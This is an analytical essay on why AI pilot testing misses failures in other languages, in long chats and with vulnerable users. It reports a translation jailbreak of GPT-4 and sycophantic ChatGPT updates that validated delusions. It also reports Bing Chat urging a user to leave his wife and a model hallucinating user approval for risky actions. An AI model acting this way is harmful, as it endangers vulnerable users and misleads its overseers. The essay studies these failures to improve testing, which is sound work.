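In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. An attacker who could try several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with about 1% in English. The results show that safety training in one language can fail to carry over to another, and that testing only in English can miss the failure. They don't show how often a current model would give harmful answers in ordinary Zulu conversations, because GPT-4 is long out of date and these were deliberate attacks.

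When a pilot is run in English, the developer's own tests will not necessarily catch the problems it misses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 says that most of its automated investigations of the model's behavior are in English. That is a reasonable place to start, since the company's staff have to read the results, but the tests and the pilot may well both miss problems that appear only in other languages. Adding more English tests or English-speaking partners would not help find those problems.

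Recruiting one partner in Brazil would help test the model in Portuguese, but perhaps only on a few subjects. A Brazilian bank's programmers, for example, would probably still ask about code. To learn how the model advises a worried parent in Portuguese, the developer needs testers who ask that kind of question in Portuguese, and the number of combinations of language and subject grows much faster than the number of partners.

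### Length of conversation

Some problems appear only after a long exchange, so a pilot with many short conversations can miss them. Conversation length depends heavily on the task. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that in Australian conversations from WildChat, image requests averaged 1.08 turns, translations 1.35 and data analysis 1.39, while tasks that needed clarification or revision ran longer.

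A small difference in the average length of conversations can make a very large difference to how many reach a given length. Suppose that after each question, the user asks another with probability q. The average conversation then has 1/(1 − q) questions, and the chance that a conversation reaches at least 15 is q¹⁴, since the user must continue 14 times. If the average is two questions, q is 0.5, and about one conversation in 16,000 reaches 15. If the average is five, q is 0.8, and about one in 23 does. Making the average 2.5 times as long therefore makes conversations of at least 15 questions about 700 times as common.

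There are probably more very long conversations than this formula predicts, because some people chat for a whole evening. That makes the average even less useful, and a developer that wants to know whether its pilot tested long conversations should count them.

Business users sometimes have long conversations. In Anthropic's June data, work associated with higher-paid occupations involved about 1.5 times as many turns as work associated with the lowest-paid. Length varied more by tool than by occupation. When people used ordinary chat or Cowork to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session for the same kind of writing had one human prompt, and the model did the rest by itself.

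In a coding partner's session, the model can therefore work for a very long time while the person spends very little time interacting with it. These sessions are a good test of whether a model still follows its instructions after hours of work, which OpenAI's long-running model failed to do, but they are poorly suited to testing what happens when someone talks to the model for two hours, argues with it, and tells it about their day.

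### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft learned about long conversations after it opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot to the public, through a waitlist, in February 2023. About two weeks later, it had admitted more than one million people in 169 countries, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*.

Microsoft had already tested an earlier version of the chatbot in India. In November 2022, more than two months before the preview opened, a user complained on one of the company's public support forums that the chatbot was rude and misbehaving.

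*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's account of the preview's first week, was mostly positive, with about 71% of testers giving the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. But Microsoft also found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the intended tone. Microsoft attributed this to very long sessions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model sometimes picking up the user's tone. It thought the tone problem took a lot of prompting and that most testers would never see it.

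Microsoft had built the chatbot as a search tool, and said it "didn't fully envision" people using it to explore the world in general and for "social entertainment". A few testers chatted with it for two hours at a time.

The next day, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* described the best-known of these long sessions, a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On February 17, Microsoft limited sessions to five questions.

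The case shows an important advantage of opt-in previews. A pilot among companies that wanted a better search engine would have produced many searches but few two-hour chats. Within about a week, the enthusiasts were having these long chats, which Microsoft had not planned for. They were also free to publish what they saw, so the company could not overlook it for long.

The 71% approval rate was much less useful because it didn't measure the extended chats where the trouble occurred. In both of its posts, Microsoft tied the figure to search and answers. A tester could approve of a well-sourced answer about train times without ever having a long conversation.

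The Indian trial suggests that a more diverse group of testers is not enough. It reached people outside Microsoft's home market, and at least one of them noticed a problem and reported it. The report may never have reached the right team, or it may have seemed unimportant to them, but the chatbot still had a similar fault when Microsoft released it to a much larger group.

The preview also didn't protect many people from the fault, because it had about a million testers. If one in 1,000 of them had a long conversation that went badly, that was about 1,000 people.

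## Differences in vulnerability, age and skill

The same reply can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. Axios' *AI sycophancy* reports that after the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, people on Reddit compared examples in which the chatbot seemed to cheer on users who said they had stopped taking their medication. An engineer who gets the same praise for mediocre code will probably just find it irritating. So even if partners saw a behavioral problem as often as the public does, they could badly underestimate the harm, because few of them are vulnerable to it.

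### Who is missing from a workplace pilot

Age rules keep most children out of early-access testing. Companies' staff are nearly all adults, and Anthropic requires users of its own consumer app to be at least 18. But Anthropic lets business customers serve minors if they add safeguards, so the maker of a homework app, unlike a bank or a software firm, could in principle include children in a pilot.

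People in a mental health crisis are scarce for a different reason. People with jobs are healthier on average than the general population, partly because severe illness keeps people out of work. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect. Many employees have depression or anxiety, but they are unlikely to discuss it on a work account.

Relying on a chatbot for company takes time and continuity, and a pilot offers little of either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 4,150 Claude conversations in which the user showed moderate or severe attachment to the AI. Users most often treated it as a substitute therapist, followed by a romantic partner. Some of the most attached users wrote "memory files" to preserve the AI's identity between sessions. An early-access tester is unlikely to form that kind of bond, because the model changes with every new snapshot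 and the job doesn't call for it.

Medical advice is a less clear case, since employees also get ill. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, cites surveys which found that one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month. A hospital or an insurer would also use a lot of medical text in a pilot, but doctors and claims staff would write most of it, and they describe illness very differently from a frightened person with a headache.

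### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The table shows how many people each share represents, and how many a developer could expect among 500 testers who resembled the public.

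| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | Expected among 500 testers | Chance of at least one among 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.35 | 30% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.75 | 53% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.75 | 53% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

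A developer would need about 2,000 typical users to have a 95% chance of including at least one person with signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and about 4,300 for signs of psychosis or mania. A longer pilot would help, but less than if each week brought new users, because the same people may show the same signs week after week.

Even if a pilot included someone who showed signs of suicidal planning, the model might respond well. If it responded badly to one in ten such people (an invented figure), a pilot with 500 testers who resembled typical users would produce 0.075 bad cases a week. Actual early-access partners would presumably produce fewer.

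OpenAI also made estimates by message. It found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages, signs of emotional attachment in 0.03%, and signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%. If a pilot of 20,000 messages had the same mix as the public's, about ten would show signs of suicidal thinking, six of emotional attachment, and two of psychosis or mania. The ten messages about suicide could easily all come from one person in one night, and they would then show little beyond how the model treats that person.

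OpenAI worked with mental health specialists on detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe signs of distress and how the model should respond. It then used the guides to estimate how common these signs were in real traffic. The company said its initial results may change materially and explained why rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users are in a crisis. If a detector finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, or about 100 people, it reports about 190 users in crisis, nearly double the true number.

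The estimates could also be too low, because a detector can't count people who never mention the problem. A sign of distress in a conversation is not a diagnosis, nor does it mean that ChatGPT caused the distress. But even if all three shares were wrong by a factor of two, a 500-person pilot would still contain at most one or two people in each group.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The study by Sharma and colleagues is closer to a count of behavioral problems, because it examined the model's behavior as well as the user's condition. The team, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto among others, analyzed 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer app, dated December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as leading a person to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their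 values.

Researchers usually can't tell from a single transcript what a user's real values are or what the user did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used one Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one to rate that potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of reality distortion, for example, the AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

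Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). For severe action distortion, where users hand over many of their personal decisions, the figure was about one in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. This figure looks higher than OpenAI's earlier one, but it counts conversations instead of people and covers a broader range of problems, so it doesn't show that distress became more common.

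In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have already adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development. At those rates, a pilot with 20,000 conversations about relationships and lifestyle would include about 1,600 cases, while one with 20,000 conversations about software development would include fewer than 200.

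Still, 200 cases would be a lot if anyone reported them, but users' ratings suggest that many might go unreported. Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. People gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their values or judgment, probably because those users often noticed and regretted it.

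So recruiting vulnerable testers would not be enough if the developer then relied on their ratings instead of examining the conversations.

Users rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative reply, so the comparison can't show that they would have rejected a more honest one. The users who gave ratings were also self-selected. The classifier is fairly rough too. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can move a conversation between mild, which the headline rates exclude, and moderate, which they include. These weaknesses matter more for the exact percentages than for an eightfold difference between subjects.

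Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the personal subjects where it was already highest. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, more vulnerable people had started giving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in Claude. If users do confide more in a product once it is familiar, they will tell a new one less during a short pilot than they eventually would.

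### Medical advice and the user's skill

Someone can be well informed about most things and still not know which of their symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, tested how much this affects the medical help people get from a language model. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants imagined being the patient in a scenario written by doctors, then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance.

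| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

During the conversations, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out necessary details. A model typically named about two possible conditions, of which only a third were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told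 to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A partner who pastes a complete case file into a model is doing something much closer to the first row of the table than to the second. If the model then gives excellent answers, the partner can truthfully report that it is good at medicine.

Trained users may do better even without a complete file. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students knew enough to judge a list of diagnoses, which Bean's participants often could not do. But the two trials used different cases and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which even doctors diagnosed only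 slightly better with a language model, and did worse than the model alone.

The Oxford trial has two important weaknesses as evidence about today's public. Its participants were pretending to be ill and worked from a written description instead of their own pain, and its models are several generations old. A newer model may respond with better questions when someone leaves out a symptom, which would narrow the gap.

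OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health product, in January 2026. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the product was also more likely to suggest less urgent care when users played down their symptoms or mentioned family or friends who did. People who don't want to make a fuss often play down their symptoms, but a tidy test case would normally leave this out.

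These results came from written cases with no human users, so they don't show how the public fares with the product. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests causes some of the failures they measure. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism of tests on which models do well, because clinicians had cleaned up the cases first. Both could be right, since a written test can make a model look worse or better than it would in a real conversation. Researchers would have to observe real conversations to find out.

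That doesn't have to take long. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that compared DeepSeek's AI with a search engine, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in just over two months.

### Snapchat's My AI

On February 27, 2023, Snap released My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to people who had chosen to pay $3.99 a month for Snapchat+. On April 19, it announced that it was opening the chatbot to all users. Snapchat had about 750 million monthly users at the time. They were very young as a group, and the app admits people from the age of 13.

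In March, while My AI was still limited to subscribers, the *Washington Post* journalist Geoffrey Fowler deliberately tested how it might treat teenagers. He told it that he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it gave him advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. In early April, Snap began telling the chatbot its users' ages, based on the birth dates in their accounts, so that its replies could reflect a user's age even if nobody mentioned it.

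Snap also said at the time that only 0.01% of My AI's replies had broken its rules. That rate covered the subscribers' conversations on every subject, so it was weak evidence of how often the chatbot would break the rules with a 14-year-old who asks about drinking. Using it to predict that would be the same mistake as applying the rule of three to people outside the sample.

In the week after Snapchat released its chatbot beyond paying subscribers, about three-quarters of US App Store reviews of Snapchat gave it one star, compared with about a third earlier in the year, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by TechCrunch. Many people objected that Snap had pinned the chatbot to the top of their list of friends and that only subscribers could remove it. Testing with subscribers could hardly have predicted this reaction, because they had paid for early access to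 new features and were poorly placed to show how people would feel about getting a chatbot they had never wanted.

In October 2023, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. It had provisionally found that the company failed to assess My AI's privacy risks adequately before launch, particularly the risks to children aged 13 to 17. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law. The case shows that Snap had not done the assessment the regulator expected for children, even after a stage with millions of paying users. It doesn't establish how many teenagers got bad advice, because the regulator was judging Snap's preparation rather than the chatbot's replies.

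### How Anthropic found the problems in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports both test results and feedback from pilot users, so readers can compare what the two methods found. The products share one underlying model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release.

Mythos 5 handled long conversations about suicide and self-harm somewhat worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test, policy experts wrote descriptions of imaginary users, including their aims and tactics, and a Claude model played these users while the model being tested responded. Mythos 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 54% of these conversations, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 58% for Fable 5.

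The numbers alone are weak evidence of a decline. Their margins of error are 14 points for Mythos 5 and 13 for Mythos Preview, so the 16-point difference between them has a margin of about 19 points (the square root of 14² + 13²). A 14-point margin suggests that Anthropic ran only about 50 conversations on Mythos 5.

The experts who read the transcripts provided better evidence. They found that Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, advice that clinicians dispute and that has not been shown to reduce the urge. It was also more likely to introduce a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user had never mentioned. Like Mythos Preview, it sometimes validated self-harm as an effective way to cope. But it was better at acknowledging someone's hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would ever change.

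Mythos 5 did not regress overall on child safety. It gave harmless replies to all the harmful single requests in that area, and in longer conversations it scored 89%, compared with Mythos Preview's 85%, a difference within the margin of error. Reviewers found that one kind of reply had become worse. When a user asked for the warning signs of grooming, as a worried parent might, Mythos 5 identified the potential for misuse but still gave more operational detail than Mythos Preview. In a few cases, the visible summary of its reasoning also contained sensitive material that the final answer rightly left out.

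Tests and expert reviewers found these well-being problems, but none of them appears among the themes that Anthropic reported from pilot use. Internal and external users said that the model stopped complex tasks early, occasionally hallucinated a user's approval for a risky action, and wrote in a dense style that was hard to follow. One would expect these complaints from people who had spent weeks giving a model long technical jobs. Anthropic listed only the themes it considered most relevant, so a pilot user may have commented on a conversation about self-harm without the comment being published.

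Anthropic responded by changing the standing instructions that the model receives in the consumer app. With a near-final version of these instructions, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 96% of the long self-harm conversations. Developers who reach the model through the API don't get the instructions automatically, so a business could unknowingly be using the version that scored 58%. A pilot in which its staff asked only about invoices would be unlikely to reveal this.

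### Testing without exposing vulnerable people

A common-sense reply to the points above, which the Fable 5 results support, is that developers don't need vulnerable people in a pilot because dedicated tests and clinicians can cover them. Giving an unfinished model to someone in a suicidal crisis to see what happens would be indefensible and very inefficient. OpenAI has a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It would need about 670,000 typical users to find 1,000 people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week.

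Clinicians can also notice problems that users might miss or even enjoy. More than 170 helped OpenAI in 2025 by writing example answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations and judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Any two reviewers agreed on 71% to 77% of replies, so a developer that relied on a single clinician would get a somewhat different verdict depending on whom it asked.

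A test score does not show how often the public will encounter a problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health tests around cases where its existing models still fell short, and that the tests' error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The tests are therefore good for comparing two models but nearly useless for predicting how many people a release will harm.

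Simulated users may also be too easy to help. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with language models playing patients, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. Anthropic's self-harm tests also use a simulated person. Failures in these tests are still informative, since a model that mishandles an articulate, cooperative simulation will probably mishandle a real person too. A good score is less reassuring, because real people in distress may be vague, change the subject for an hour, or mention the worst part only in passing.

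Long conversations pose a particular difficulty. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that safeguards could break down in them, and said the company was also working on cases where someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. The severe crises that Sharma and colleagues describe typically unfolded over 30 to 200 or more exchanges. OpenAI has since built tests from long conversations especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them.

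Even a safeguard that a developer has planned can fail in an unexpected way. TechTarget reported that outside researchers tested ChatGPT Health and found it was less likely to direct users to the US crisis line when they described a specific plan to harm themselves than when they gave no details. The researchers found this with written cases, which supports the use of dedicated tests, but only after the product had reached millions of people.

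The most serious objection is that somebody has to think of the test first. OpenAI announced in October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. The August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 27% of the deliberately difficult mental health conversations the company had collected by then, and the updated version met them in 92%. OpenAI could make that improvement quickly once it had a test, but hundreds of millions of people had been using the earlier version in the meantime.

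## Differences in tolerance for odd behavior

Early users may forgive a model's faults more readily than the public, because they value its new abilities, expect an unfinished product to be rough, and often know a workaround, such as rewording a request or starting a new conversation. They may also be harsher, because they push a product harder than most people and some of them enjoy finding faults. A low number of complaints in an early test is therefore much more reassuring if the users are harsh than if they are forgiving.

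Ordinary software has a much longer history of public testing than AI models do, so most of the useful numbers come from there.

### Beta testers

In 2010, Mozilla surveyed people testing a beta, or unfinished public version, of its Firefox 4 browser. More than 30,000 people replied, about 7% of the testers (*Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?*, 2010). Of these respondents, 96% were male, over three-quarters were under 35, and 71% rated themselves technically advanced. Mozilla called the sample "far from representative" of Firefox users in general.

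These testers were unusual, but not necessarily forgiving. Video games provide better evidence of how forgiving early users are. Steam, the largest online store for PC games, lets studios sell unfinished games, and buyers can post reviews before and after the official release. By March 2016, 396 games had been sold unfinished and then officially released. The median share of positive reviews was 88% before release and 69% after. Early buyers also wrote more on the games' forums, with a median of 0.04 posts per owner before release and 0.02 after, and their posts were mostly concrete questions and suggestions.

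Early buyers rated games leniently but discussed the games' problems openly, so a studio that looked only at the ratings would have thought it had little to fix. Early buyers may have been lenient because they like that kind of game most, or because a studio looks after a small group of buyers better than a crowd. Either way, their ratings were a poor guide to what later buyers would think.

People who are eager to find faults don't necessarily write useful reports. Ko and Chilana (2010), in *user feedback in software evolution*, studied 496,766 bug reports about Mozilla's software from a 15-year period. Outsiders who were not developers filed 54% of the reports and were most active before a release. Only 13% of their reports led to a fix, and 42% repeated a problem already reported. About 8,000 people, or 6% of these outsiders, filed half of the reports that led to fixes. They had learned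 over several years how to write a good report. A developer may therefore learn more from a few practiced testers than from many keen ones, but the practiced testers are probably even less like the public.

Ko and Chilana also classified 1,000 of the outsiders' reports by the expectation that the software had violated. Reports were least likely to lead to a fix when they were based on one person's idea of what the software should do, or on how similar programs behaved. Complaints about a chatbot's tone may also be less likely to lead to a fix. Everyone agrees that a crash is a fault, but a tester who finds a model too gushing can report only a personal reaction, and another tester may like the same tone.

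Developers can overlook even a severe fault that testers have reported. In October 2018, Microsoft paused a Windows 10 update that had deleted some users' files. Several of its volunteer testers, called Windows Insiders, had reported the deletions months earlier, according to BetaNews' *Windows Insiders reported the Windows 10 file deletion problem to Microsoft*. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* explains that the testers could describe only the symptom, and Microsoft mistook their reports for a different bug.

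According to Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018), the update deleted files in only 0.01% of installations. At that rate, 20,000 testers would see about two cases. Microsoft responded by letting testers mark how severe a problem was, so that a serious report would stand out even if few people had made it. The fault came partly from code Microsoft had added after users complained that an earlier update left empty duplicate folders on their computers. The code was meant to remove the duplicates, but in some cases it removed folders with files in them.

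Testers' tolerance matters much less when the software reports faults automatically. When Mozilla asked users of pre-release Firefox to send it performance data, fewer than 3% agreed. Mozilla worried that such a small group would be unrepresentative, so it compared the start-up times of people who sent the data with those of nearly all users. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) reports that the times differed by about 2%, well within the margin of error.

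This gives some support to automated monitoring of AI pilots, which can catch problems that users tolerate. But a browser starts in much the same way whoever opens it, while a model's behavior depends on what the user writes, so monitoring will miss any problem that the pilot users' conversations never trigger.

### Heavy users in A/B tests

An A/B test can give too much weight to enthusiasts even when the developer picks participants at random. Only people who use the product during the test can take part, and frequent users are more likely to do so. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, illustrate this with a website that has 200 users. Half are heavy users who visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users.

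Someone who uses a product on a given day with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of appearing at least once in a k-day test. In the website example, a one-week test includes nearly everyone. The bias lasts much longer if light users use the product very rarely. In the following invented example, half of a product's users open it every day and half open it about once a month (p = 1/30).

| Length of test | Chance that a light user appears | Heavy users' share of the test |
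|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 97% |
| 7 days | 21% | 83% |
| 14 days | 38% | 73% |
| 28 days | 61% | 62% |

The correct share is 50%, and even a four-week test gives heavy users too much weight.

The effect on the final result can still be modest. Wang and colleagues simulated a two-week test in which people who used the product more also benefited more from the change. The test overestimated the benefit by about 7%, or by about 11% when they added a novelty effect, meaning that people responded more strongly while the change was new. A statistical correction removed nearly all of the first error and about two-thirds of the second. The researchers report that the correction also brought the results of short tests closer to those of long ones in several real datasets, but they give no figures for this.

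Some heavy chatbot users are lonely, and not necessarily enthusiastic about technology. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month as they used it daily. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations had more emotional content. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the poor outcomes, but it does suggest that a short A/B test that overweights heavy users may also overweight people who especially welcome a chatbot that sounds like a friend.

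### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The article describes the MIT research, among other episodes, and gives the most detailed account of who tested the sycophantic update of April 2025.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. They picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested those on some users. One version, called HH internally, did best. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

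The expert testers were OpenAI's own model designers. Before a launch, they talk to the new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". They judge whether it feels helpful and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Model Behavior, a small team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, checked HH. According to one member, the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

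OpenAI didn't explain why some of its experts had focused on tone rather than sycophancy. One likely reason is that they were responsible for tone, and people with that job tend to describe what they notice in terms of tone. Another is that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from ordinary warmth until the user is wrong about something important. "I'm proud of you" is a slightly gushing reply to someone who has passed an exam. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes ChatGPT giving much the same reply to a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. An expert who spent an afternoon chatting about work and hobbies could easily have noticed the excessive warmth without discovering that it could be dangerous.

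According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. These accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. If the employees are right, the experts recognized the fault, and the mistake was mostly the decision to launch.

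OpenAI gave the experts' impression less weight than the A/B result and its automated tests, both of which looked good. By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI used the same kind of rating, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from ChatGPT users, to help train the update and to help judge it. A model trained partly to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, even if it has not become more helpful. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without removing this bias.

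After the launch, the company's most vocal users were the first to complain that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly, and some set out to show it. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update within two days of finishing the rollout. The early complaints are good evidence that enthusiasts are harsher than other users, at least about flattery this blatant.

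The A/B test is also strong evidence against blaming the whole episode on unrepresentative testers. Its participants were ordinary ChatGPT users, though perhaps with too many heavy users among them, and they preferred the faulty version. The backlash doesn't prove that most people disliked the update, because a chatbot with so many users can draw many complaints even when the typical user is content. A perfectly representative sample might therefore also have preferred the update, as long as OpenAI measured only what people liked.

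Users were much slower to object to the previous version, a late-March update known internally as GG. OpenAI went back to it, although Sam Altman had described the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. GG remained the default partly because OpenAI didn't want to lose its gains in math, science and coding. People suspect early users of making the same trade, accepting odd behavior in exchange for new ability, but here OpenAI made it for everyone.

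In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were a warning about the chatbot's behavior, but they were full of praise, so a company that sorted its mail into complaints and compliments would have counted them as compliments.

### Whether OpenAI used the "alpha" phase

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to use the opt-in alpha phase only "in some cases". Georgetown Law concluded in July 2025 that outsiders could not tell whether the company had made the promised fixes.

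OpenAI seems to have later run opt-in testing under that name, at least for programmers. AllMind's *OpenAI rolls out GPT Codex Alpha with early access to new models* (2025), a brief item on a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI began offering early access to coding models in autumn 2025 through an opt-in program called Codex Alpha. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* (2025) reports that a list of "Alpha models" appeared in ChatGPT that September, apparently by mistake. The list included experimental versions of ChatGPT's agent, which would mainly have interested researchers and power users.

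Neither case shows that OpenAI has tested a change in ChatGPT's personality in an opt-in phase, which the April failure showed was needed. The partners who got GPT-5.6 first in 2026 used it through the API rather than ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade may be too powerful to launch*. An alpha phase for programmers is useful, but it would have the same exposure gap as a partner pilot.

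Testers in a consumer alpha might well have flagged HH, since the people who volunteer for one are probably much like the vocal users who hated it. They would have been less likely to flag GG, which those users had tolerated for a month.

In August 2025, OpenAI merged its Model Behavior team into the larger team that trains models after their initial training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. Model Behavior had about 14 researchers, including the experts who had noticed the problem. The merger could give those experts' impressions more influence over training, or make it harder for them to object to a colleague's work.

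### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and made it ChatGPT's default model in place of GPT-4o. Early testers were enthusiastic. Simon Willison, who had used it for two weeks before the launch, called it his new favorite model and wrote that it rarely made mistakes on the kinds of tasks he used models for. The coding company Cursor praised its intelligence and personality. OpenAI published Cursor's comment in its own launch material, which was unlikely to include a hostile review.

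Many people who were attached to GPT-4o disliked GPT-5's personality, which they found colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, recorded about a week after the launch, Heath says users missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI quickly brought it back.

The early testers may have noticed no coldness, rather than being more tolerant of it, because someone who asks a model to repair a program isn't relying on it for friendship. OpenAI later estimated how many users are emotionally attached to ChatGPT. At that rate, about a million of its 700 million weekly users at the time of the launch would have been attached to it. That is enough people to produce many complaints, but a small group of testers might include none of them.

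It is debatable whether the coldness was a fault. OpenAI had made GPT-5 less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking, which was roughly what critics of GPT-4o had wanted. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5 before the launch with users attached to GPT-4o, it would have learned that they would be upset, but it would still have had to decide whether to give them what they wanted.

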